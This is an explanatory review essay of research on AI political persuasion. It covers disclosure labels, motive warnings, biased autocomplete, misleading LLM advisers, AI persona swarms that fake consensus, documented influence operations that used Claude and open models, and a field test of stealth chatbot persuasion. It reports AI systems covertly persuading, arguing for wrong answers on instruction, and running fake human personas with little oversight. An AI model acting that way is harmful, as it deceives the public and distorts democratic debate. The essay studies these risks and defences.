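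Average support rose by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale, but everyone read a message, so only the differences between the labels are clean estimates of an effect. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those whose label named a human policy expert (−2.89 to 0.80), but chance could explain both differences.

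The comparison with no label is more useful for policy, because human writing would carry no label under most proposals. The lower end of that interval is a loss of 1.73 points, about 18% of the average change. The experiment therefore makes a large protective effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply overlooked it.

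Some features of the design may have hidden an effect. The label credited the AI with expertise, and that prestige could have offset some distrust, so a plain "written by AI" label might have a larger effect. The researchers also chose issues on which few people had firm views, and the 2025 preprint of the study describes messages built on evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade regardless of who wrote them. The data date from July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then. Messages with the AI label moved older participants 3.13 points less than messages with the human label. Age was the only one of five characteristics for which the researchers found such a difference, so the result needs replication.

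Earlier research gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These findings can be reconciled with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who point out that people's ratings of a political message are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. An AI label could therefore lower people's opinion of an argument without reducing its effect on their views.

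Labels also seem to matter more for pictures than for written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on a post with an AI-generated image believed the post's central claim less, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph is evidence because a camera was there, so learning that an AI made it removes most of its value as evidence. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

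In conversation, a label may add little to what people have already guessed. Most participants in the puzzle experiment recognised GPT-5, whereas 31% of readers of the unlabelled policy messages guessed that an AI had written them and 39% guessed that a person had. Still, people may be slightly less persuaded when they learn that their partner is an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. Their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a person. Gallegos and colleagues cite another set of conversations in which the label made no significant difference.

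Those who think covert advocacy wrongs people whether or not it works still have a reason to support labels, because a label tells listeners who is addressing them.

### Warnings that name a motive

Political opponents of an AI company have a reason to go beyond labelling its output as AI-written and accuse the AI of bias. Donald Trump calls AI "woke", and some Democrats accuse it of racial and gender bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such attacks affect persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on one of six subjects, for example by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists'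 view without making anything up.

Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read an even-handed notice that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Republicans in this group read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

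On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the longer one by 28% (16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% abandoned it after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning. The even-handed notice had almost no effect, differing from the blank screen by 0.03 points (standard error 0.09), according to the study's February 2026 preprint.

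The researchers used another LLM to compare the transcripts and found that people who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. Knowing about a possible motive seems to have given them a reason to look for counterarguments.

In this case, however, the AI was arguing for the expert view, so the warnings left people closer to beliefs that most economists reject. A politician could use the same method to shield supporters from accurate information. The longer warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general, by 0.10 standard deviations, and made people less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. A warning that protects people from a dishonest campaign may therefore also make them resist a well-founded correction.

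#### A general warning against a specific one

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested warnings that did not mention parties. Participants in the main warning group read that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced participants' movement towards the AI's position by 1.81 points on a 0–100 scale.

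The second experiment tested a newer model, Grok 4.5, with 1,216 participants and 15 political issues. Some participants saw the general warning, and others saw the same warning plus a sentence stating whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 6.51) and the specific one by 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93). Both effects were on the border of statistical significance, and the difference between them was negligible (p = 0.86). Telling people the direction apparently added little, perhaps because it soon becomes clear when an AI argues against someone's view for several exchanges.

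Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change by 48% (37% to 60%), with no significant loss of trust in generative AI. That percentage depends on the pooling method. When they averaged the reduction in points instead, they got 2.06 points, roughly a quarter of the 8.42-point average change among people who saw no warning. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a corrected estimate, but it suggests caution about the 48% figure.

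Some of the 8.42 points may also not reflect persuasion. The AI usually argued against people's starting views, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. A warning can't reduce that drift, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than dividing the reduction by 8.42 suggests. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

Even on the larger estimate, about half of the change remained after the warning. Apparent neutrality helps an AI advocate, but most of the advocate's influence in the study of economic beliefs, and perhaps half here, did not depend on people thinking it had no agenda. That fits the evidence that AI advocates persuade largely by supplying claims.

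### Writing with a biased assistant

Research on people who were not debating found a very different result. Writing assistants suggest the next words of an email or essay, and their suggestions can favor one side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found that such an assistant shifted its users' opinions about social media. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* and described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

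In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, and others could accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions shifted.

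For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. They then used GPT-4 to build an assistant that leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's. Most users thought it was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

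"Nothing" may be slightly too strong. Suppose each group had about 250 people, answers had a standard deviation of 1 point, and the assistant moved opinion by 0.45 points. The margin of error for a comparison between two groups would then be about 0.18 points. A warning that halved the effect would remove about 0.22 points and would probably show up, but one that cut it by a quarter would remove only 0.11 and could go unnoticed. On these assumptions, the result conflicts with the 48% reduction that Orchinik and Rand report but is compatible with the 28% reduction for the partisan warning.

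### Learning from a bad record

People may not need warnings if they can learn for themselves which assistants to distrust. Jones and colleagues tested this with their puzzles. An LLM adviser argued for an assigned answer on four questions in a row and was right every time, half the time or never. It then disagreed with the participant on a fifth question. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

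| Final question | Participants learn the correct answers | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: one they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: one they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: one they were confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

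Some people would have switched answers anyway, especially if they had been guessing. The researchers estimated that share from each person's confidence, c, where 0 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

In the first two experiments, average confidence on the final question was a little over 0.2, so about 40% of people would have switched by chance. In the third it was 0.95, so only about 3% would have switched by chance. On that question the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Among people who got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four talked 48% out of a correct answer they were almost sure of. The reliable adviser persuaded 38%, a difference that chance could explain.

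People trusted the adviser from the first question and lost that trust only when they learned that it had been wrong. All participants had read a notice that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. The experiments had no group without this notice, so they can't show whether it helped, but it didn't prevent people from relying on a bad adviser.

A good record can also make an adviser's wrong answers more persuasive. In the first experiment, advisers that had been right four times then persuaded people of a wrong answer in 96% of cases, although this rests on only 24 conversations. In the fourth experiment, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success rate on the final question to 90%, compared with 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers gained little from a perfect record (51% against 45%). People might therefore trust a slanted assistant on politics because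 it has been reliable about recipes and spreadsheets, although these experiments tested only one kind of question in a single session.

In politics, people rarely get the kind of feedback that helped these participants. Someone who accepts an assistant's forecast about rent caps may wait years to see what happens, and economists may then disagree about the cause. Even with feedback, participants whose adviser was always wrong thought it about as likely to be making mistakes as to be misleading them deliberately, though the adviser, GPT-4.5, was following instructions to argue for the wrong answer. A warning about an adviser's motive gives people information they may not get from experience alone.

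### Why the results differ

Orchinik and Rand's comparison is evidence against the idea that only specific warnings work, because their general warning did about as well as the one that named the direction. The general warning led people to expect systems that someone might have told to persuade them, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice described bias as a leftover flaw that designers were trying to remove. A label saying only that an AI wrote the text gives even less reason for suspicion, because an AI can write an honest summary as easily as propaganda.

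So a notice's effect may depend on whether it discloses a motive. Courts and newspapers treat human sources similarly, because knowing that an expert witness is working for the defendant is more useful than knowing that the witness sometimes makes mistakes. But the two studies used different subjects and outcome scales, so the contrast between their notices is only suggestive.

Some evidence does suggest that warnings can make people rely less on AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI model. In two of them, warnings about error made people follow the model's mistakes less often, even when the warning was general and mentioned no motive. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping, but it reduced the bias they showed when they later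 worked alone. Because classification has right answers, people who are on their guard may catch errors that they couldn't catch in a political argument.

That third experiment suggests why a warning might fail during writing. In a debate, the AI's claims are presented as someone else's position, and people who suspect a motive can answer back, as participants in the partisan experiment did. A writing suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence, with no opponent to answer. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall one side's arguments more easily. The last of these would best explain why people who rejected every suggestion still shifted their opinions. A warning before the essay does little to prevent any of this, and the researchers wonder whether it would have to appear beside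 each suggestion.

The warnings that worked may also have done so because people who had just read that an AI would try to manipulate them didn't want to admit that it had succeeded, and so moved the slider less. People in the writing experiments had less reason to do this, since most didn't believe the assistant had influenced them. If this explains much of the difference, warnings do more to protect people's self-image than to keep an AI from changing their opinions.

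### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could resolve most of this by testing different notices in the same study. They would randomly assign people either to debate a policy with an AI or to write an essay about it with the AI's suggestions, and the same model would make the same arguments in both tasks. Participants would see no notice, a label saying that an AI wrote the text, a notice that AI makes mistakes, or a statement of who had instructed the AI and what they wanted. Half of each group would get a slanted assistant and half an accurate one that gave both sides in proportion to the evidence. The notice about instructions would be true in every case.

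Testing a notice with both a slanted assistant and an accurate one shows whether it protects people and whether it also makes them discount accurate information. A good notice would reduce the slanted assistant's influence and leave the accurate one's nearly intact. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only a truthful AI, and the AI in Orchinik and Rand's experiments always pushed one side, so neither study can show whether warned people become more discerning or just harder to persuade.

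Because people are reluctant to admit that they were persuaded, the researchers would ask about the policy again two weeks later, in an apparently unrelated survey. They would also bring some participants back for several sessions and give half of them feedback on factual claims. This would show whether a notice loses its effect as people get used to it, and whether trust earned on other subjects carries over to politics.

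Two tasks, four notices and two assistants make 16 groups. As in the proposed test of selective evidence, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups takes about 625 people in each. Detecting that a notice works 2 points better in a debate than in an essay takes twice as many people per group, because the comparison involves four groups instead of two. The study would therefore need 1,250 people per group, or 20,000 in all.

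If the statement of motive reduced the slanted assistant's influence in debates but not in essays, a warning at the start of a chat would be useful, but writing tools would need some other safeguard. If it reduced the accurate assistant's influence just as much, the warning would make people more resistant to AI in general, and anyone who wanted the public to ignore good evidence could use it.

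## How AI personas can distort perceived consensus

If most commenters under a news story favour a rent cap, a reader may take this as a sign of what people in the city think, even without trusting any of the commenters. Anyone who runs enough of the accounts can therefore make either side look like the majority.

Experiments show that people respond to what others seem to think, and AI and social media companies have described thousands of fake accounts that AI systems write for or run. But no published study appears to show that such accounts have changed a real public's beliefs about what most of its members think.

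### Why the views of others carry weight

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group. People may take others' opinions as evidence of what is true, and they may also feel pressure to agree because others could think badly of them for disagreeing.

In Solomon Asch's classic demonstration of conformity, groups of students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In his 1956 report, 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time in those rounds, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Three opponents had about as much effect as a larger group, but a single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the effect.

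Later researchers have mostly found conformity too, but to varying degrees. Perrin and Spencer (1980) saw only one conforming answer in 396 rounds with British science students. Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. In Switzerland, Franzen and Mader (2023) found that participants conformed 33% of the time, or 25% when paid for correct answers. When the questions were political statements, participants followed the group 38% of the time.

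Asch's participants conformed less when they had a single ally, which suggests that a fake majority is fragile in an open forum, where one real opponent can encourage others. They also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately instead of giving them in front of the group. Most readers of a comment section never post, so they feel little pressure to conform, and a fake majority would influence them mainly as false evidence.

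Pressure matters more for people deciding whether to speak. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people fear isolation and watch which views are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing say less, which makes it look weaker and silences more of them. In surveys, she asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who raised a political subject, and people who thought their side was gaining were more willing to join the conversation.

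Later research only weakly supports the idea that people are less willing to express an opinion when they think few others share it. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between how much support people thought their opinion had and their willingness to express it was about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in willingness. The link was stronger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours, whom a stranger's fake account can't easily replace.

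People also misjudge majorities without anyone deceiving them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Prentice and Miller (1993) found that students at Princeton thought the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. This can't be true of students on average, so they had misread one another. Later studies have found the same pattern in many settings. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans guessed the figure was 37% to 43%.

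Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour. In a study in Saudi Arabia (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), most of the young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Of those told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

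If a true figure can do this, a false one probably can too, as long as people believe it. The Saudi men had good reason to believe theirs, because researchers had collected it from men in the same room, whereas a forum reader has only an impression of what strangers think.

### What 60 personas do to a forum

Suppose 200 people comment on a proposed rent cap and 80 of them, or 40%, support it. An operator adds 60 personas who all support it. Apparent support becomes

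(80 + 60) ÷ (200 + 60) = 140 ÷ 260 ≈ 54%

Nobody has changed their mind, but a clear majority against the cap now looks like a narrow majority for it. Opponents led 120 to 80, so 41 personas would have been enough to reverse the apparent majority. If only 40 of the 200 people had supported the cap, the operator would have needed 121. Faking a majority therefore takes fewer personas when opinion is closely divided or the forum is small. Where 12 people oppose a plan and 8 support it, five personas are enough.

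Learning that some accounts are fake only partly corrects a reader's impression of public opinion. Suppose 140 of the 260 accounts support the cap, and a reader learns that 60 accounts are fake, but not which ones. The reader still can't tell whether most real commenters support the cap. If all the fakes support it, real support is 80 out of 200, or 40%. If they all oppose it, real support is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

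The personas could also drive real opponents away, as Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts. If 30 of the 120 opponents stopped commenting, apparent support would rise from 54% to 61%. The research found only weak correlations, so a smaller loss is more likely. If six opponents stopped commenting, apparent support would rise only to 55%.

### The forecast of AI swarms

The main warning that AI personas can distort perceived consensus comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), by 22 researchers in computer science, psychology and other fields. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work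 on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule. Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that could change this:

- Thousands of personas could coordinate among themselves, with only occasional direction from a central point.
- They could map a social network, find the communities that matter to the campaign and speak to each in terms of its own beliefs.
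- Their posts and profiles could pass for those of ordinary people.
- They could try out many versions of a message and spread the one that gets the best response.
- They could stay in a community for a long time and shift its language and norms gradually.

A central concern about AI personas is synthetic consensus. Personas in left-wing and right-wing communities could back the same claim, making it seem to have support from both sides. Readers might then spread the claim themselves.

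They predict other harms too. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician in what looks like spontaneous public anger, until the target withdraws from public life. Fabricated discussion could also end up in the text companies use to train future LLMs. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network already seems to be trying this, since it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. As people learn how much online speech is fake, they might retreat to private groups or listen only to celebrities and established politicians.

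Schroeder and colleagues argue that these harms are more likely where platforms reward engagement regardless of who produces it, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on news outlets they can hold to account. Platforms lose money if users leave in disgust, so they have a reason to act, though they may do only enough to keep people engaged.

They also expect swarms to tip social norms, and cite an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018). Groups of 20 to 30 people agreed on a name for a face in a picture, and then members planted by the researchers pushed a different name. Once the planted members made up about a quarter of the group, they could usually convert everyone else. The 60 personas in the rent-cap forum would be 23% of the commenters, close to that threshold. But the participants in the experiment earned money by matching their partners and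 had no reason to prefer one name over another. A landlord who would lose income under a rent cap has a reason to hold out.

### Experiments with artificial agreement

The most realistic evidence that a little fake support can attract real support predates LLMs. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where readers voted comments up or down, and randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single fake up-vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect because other readers cancelled them out. However, voting for a comment is a much smaller step than changing an opinion.

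AI agents can also create pressure through their number. In *Multi-Agents Are Social Groups* (2024), Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. Participants who talked with several agents felt more pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. This is the clearest evidence that the number of AI agents matters in itself, although the study used a chat window rather than a public forum.

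People somewhat resist views they think come from an AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) mixed people and LLM agents in groups that tried to agree on a description over 40 rounds of paired exchanges. Participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they judged to be an AI. That reluctance shrank in groups with a high proportion of agents, which is the situation a swarm of AI personas would try to create. However, the comparison relies on participants' guesses, and some may have decided that a partner was an AI because they disliked what it wrote. The findings also may not carry over to policy debates, where agreement is harder to reach.

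There is less evidence on whether fake accounts silence people, and much of it comes from simulations. Ross and colleagues (2019) simulated a social network in which people speak up or fall silent depending on the views around them. They found that bots making up 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to reverse the apparent majority. The simulation assumes that this "spiral of silence" occurs, but research on real people supports it only weakly.

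Newer simulations are far larger but have the same limitation. Schroeder (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated whole influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on an artificial platform and recorded which simulated users saw what and how their beliefs changed. The researcher sets the rules for how beliefs change, so the results can help people study how a campaign works but can't show how much it would persuade a real audience.

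### Covert operations on record

AI-backed fake personas are already in use. In a 2025 case that Anthropic disclosed, an operator who sold political influence to clients used Claude to run more than 100 personas. According to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, the personas interacted with thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X to support or oppose European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests.

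Every covert network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. One network, which Meta traced to individuals in Israel and thinks worked for several clients, ran pages posing as local news sources and activists. Automated accounts left AI-written comments tailored to each post, which made the pages look popular and helped them reach more people.

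Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar method in Kenya. One person had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The person used the same template to advertise shops.

Operators can also inflate view counts and rig polls. A platform that sold election services in Malaysia let its users set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million. Russian operators whom Meta linked to a Moscow-founded state organisation ran surveys with leading questions in the name of an invented research institute in Moldova, then advertised the results as statistics. A rigged poll distorts perceived consensus more directly than fake comments do, because it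 gives readers a figure for public opinion instead of leaving them to estimate one.

Some personas try to influence one speaker instead of a whole audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. False approval may lead a real person to say more, the reverse of the spiral of silence, and the influencer's real followers would then hear it from someone they trust.

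#### How far these operations reached

Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. Meta reports how many accounts followed the fake ones. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) summarises another case from Meta's report, in which Iranian accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities.

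| Operation | Described by | Fake accounts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Not stated | Category One |
| French advertising agency with fake news sites for several countries | Anthropic | About 70 outlet accounts and more than 250 commenters | Category Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic | About 1,000 | Category Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | About 300 | Category Three |
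| Influence-for-hire network based in Israel | Meta | 1,259 | About 248,000 followers on Instagram |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | Combat Antisemitism Movement | 35 | About 79,400 followers |

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and that the operations with the widest reach used state radio and television. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most got no visible response. The follower counts look more impressive, but some followers may also be fake, and people can follow an account that posts memes without accepting its politics.

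These reports cover only operations that a company caught, some of them before they could build an audience. An AI company also can't see what people do with open models on their own computers. The cases therefore can't show how common successful operations are.

#### Are swarms already here?

A New York Times article from September 2026, reprinted by The Indian Express as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, came closest to describing the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues forecast. US officials and researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely available Chinese models to create hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts and posted from them with very little human involvement. The officials were not authorised to speak publicly, so outsiders can't check much of the report. The Iranian network had nearly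 80,000 followers, which suggests it was the same one that Meta had removed.

Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) describes the campaigns as relatively crude. One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, said that its agents were a defensive research experiment and that it does not run influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, the firm's co-founder said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts it bought had worked and that the agents' comments had not been very successful. He had an interest in playing down the results, but a failure rate of about 90% also shows that buying many accounts cheaply does not guarantee a large crowd of working personas.

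In August, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen such agents used at scale. Walulya (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, reached a similar conclusion in October about fully autonomous swarms. Walulya distinguishes these swarms from personas that a person manages centrally and from people who write with AI's help. Nearly all the documented cases are of the latter two kinds. In Africa, where the paper examines Mali and Ethiopia, models' weaker command of local languages may limit swarms, but it also weakens the tools for defending against them.

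Companies have documented large numbers of AI-written personas, and officials have described a few crude networks run by AI agents. Persistent swarms that join communities, adapt to them and shift their norms are still a forecast. But the market for such services is growing. Marcus and colleagues point to Doublespeed, a venture-funded company that advertises the ability to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts".

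### Agreement that nobody organised

Similar opinions can also spread without fake accounts. Suppose 50 residents each ask an AI assistant about a rent cap before a public meeting. If the assistants give similar answers, the same few arguments will come up many times at the meeting. Even if the residents are all sincere, their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independently formed opinions would be.

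A formula shows how much weaker. Suppose each of n people makes an estimate, with errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. Independent errors tend to cancel out, as in Condorcet's result, but shared errors don't. The average of n correlated estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

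If the opinions of 50 people are uncorrelated, they count as 50 independent opinions. If the correlation between them is r = 0.3, they count as 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 ÷ 15.7, or about 3. At that correlation, even a thousand people would count as only 3.3. A correlation of 0.05 reduces the count for 50 people to about 14.

Personas run by one operator have an r of 1, so they count as one voice however many there are. Someone who knew that one operator ran the 60 personas in the rent-cap forum would count them as a single supporter, which puts support at 81 out of 201, or 40%.

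In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Asking a second assistant for confirmation is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

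AI models give similar answers even to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver.

It is unknown how much of this similarity passes into people's opinions. The value of 0.3 in the example is invented, and a tenant and a landlord will draw different conclusions from the same answer. Newspapers and television have also long given large audiences the same arguments, but viewers know their neighbours may have watched the same programme. A conversation with an assistant is private and responds to the user's own words, so two people who reach the same view this way may each think they worked it out alone.

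### Why sceptics doubt that fake crowds matter

Sceptics can point to the best-studied covert campaign on social media, which had no measurable effect on opinions. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the election and compared their answers with what had appeared in their feeds. As Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, the study found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Bail and colleagues (2020) also found no substantial effects on political attitudes among Americans who had interacted with such accounts in late 2017.

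The pattern fits Simon and Altay's claim that misinformation in general mostly reaches people who already agree with it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran the 2016 operation, which limited its speed and its ability to learn from mistakes. They also think part of its purpose was to spread distrust, which a survey of policy opinions would miss. The first point is a reasonable basis for expecting larger effects from AI, but it isn't evidence of them. The second makes the claim harder to test, unless researchers measure distrust directly.

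A survey of 1,500 people would also miss small effects. By a rough calculation, comparing two halves of the sample on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 reliably detects only differences of at least about 3.7 points. The Russian campaign could have shifted opinion by one point without the survey detecting it, although that would be a small effect for a national operation.

The studies of 2016 asked people what they thought, not what they believed most others thought. A fake majority should change perceived consensus before it changes people's own opinions, so measuring perceived consensus would be a more sensitive test. Researchers could build a realistic forum about a local policy, recruit real commenters, and randomly vary whether AI personas make up none, a tenth or a quarter of the accounts. They would then ask participants what share of local residents support the policy and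 what they think of it themselves, count how many post, and tell everyone the truth afterwards. They could also borrow a condition from *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which AI agents change sides one after another during a discussion. Watching others change sides may be more persuasive than meeting a fixed majority.

The effect on perceived consensus would be fairly easy to detect. If the personas raised people's estimates of local support by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 25, a study would need about 400 people per group. If only a fifth of that shift carried over into people's own opinions, detecting the 1-point effect would require 10,000 people per group.

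A platform could run a similar test on a real operation. When it removes a network, it could tell a random half of the users who saw the posts which accounts were fake and what a proper poll found. It would tell the other half a few weeks later, after surveying both. If the notified users lowered their estimate of support for the operator's position but kept their own opinions, the sceptics would be right that fake crowds change little beyond people's impressions of what others think. If their own opinions also moved away from that position, the fake majority had persuaded people, and the effect had lasted at least until the correction.

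## Whether experimental effects carry over to real politics

Participants in the experiments that found effects of about 10 points were paid to stay, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's text at once. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues ran one of these experiments in March 2025 for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and the software ended chats with the AI advocate after 500 seconds.

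Chen and colleagues use an older idea from political science, that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most research on AI advocates tests only acceptance, because it measures attitude change "under enforced exposure" (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*). Sceptics think AI advocates mostly fail at the first step, and a long field experiment now supports this view.

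### Eight weeks with a stealth advocate

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla registered the study plan in advance.

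Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and would be 0.9 and 9 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

The third group makes the result hard to dismiss. Its shift is close to the roughly 10 points found in earlier experiments, and to the 20.3 percentage points that Chen and colleagues measured for chatbots arguing about immigration. So Kalla's participants were no harder to persuade than other people, and the policy was no harder a subject. They changed their minds when a chatbot set out to argue with them, but hardly at all when it waited for a chance to make its case. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies,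 because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

#### How to read the small effect

The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the stealth chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. It combines how often people raised the subject with how far they moved when they did:

average effect = share of users who raised the topic × effect on those users

If one user in five raised the issue, those users moved by 0.034 ÷ 0.2 = 0.17 standard deviations, almost half the effect of the open conversation. Stealth persuasion would then work when the issue comes up, which is rare but would happen more often during an election, when more people ask about politics. If everyone raised the issue, each user moved by only 0.034, so stealth persuasion would be weak even when the issue comes up. That would make sense if AI advocates persuade by fitting dozens of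 claims into a conversation, since an assistant can't do that unnoticed when answering a question about a household budget.

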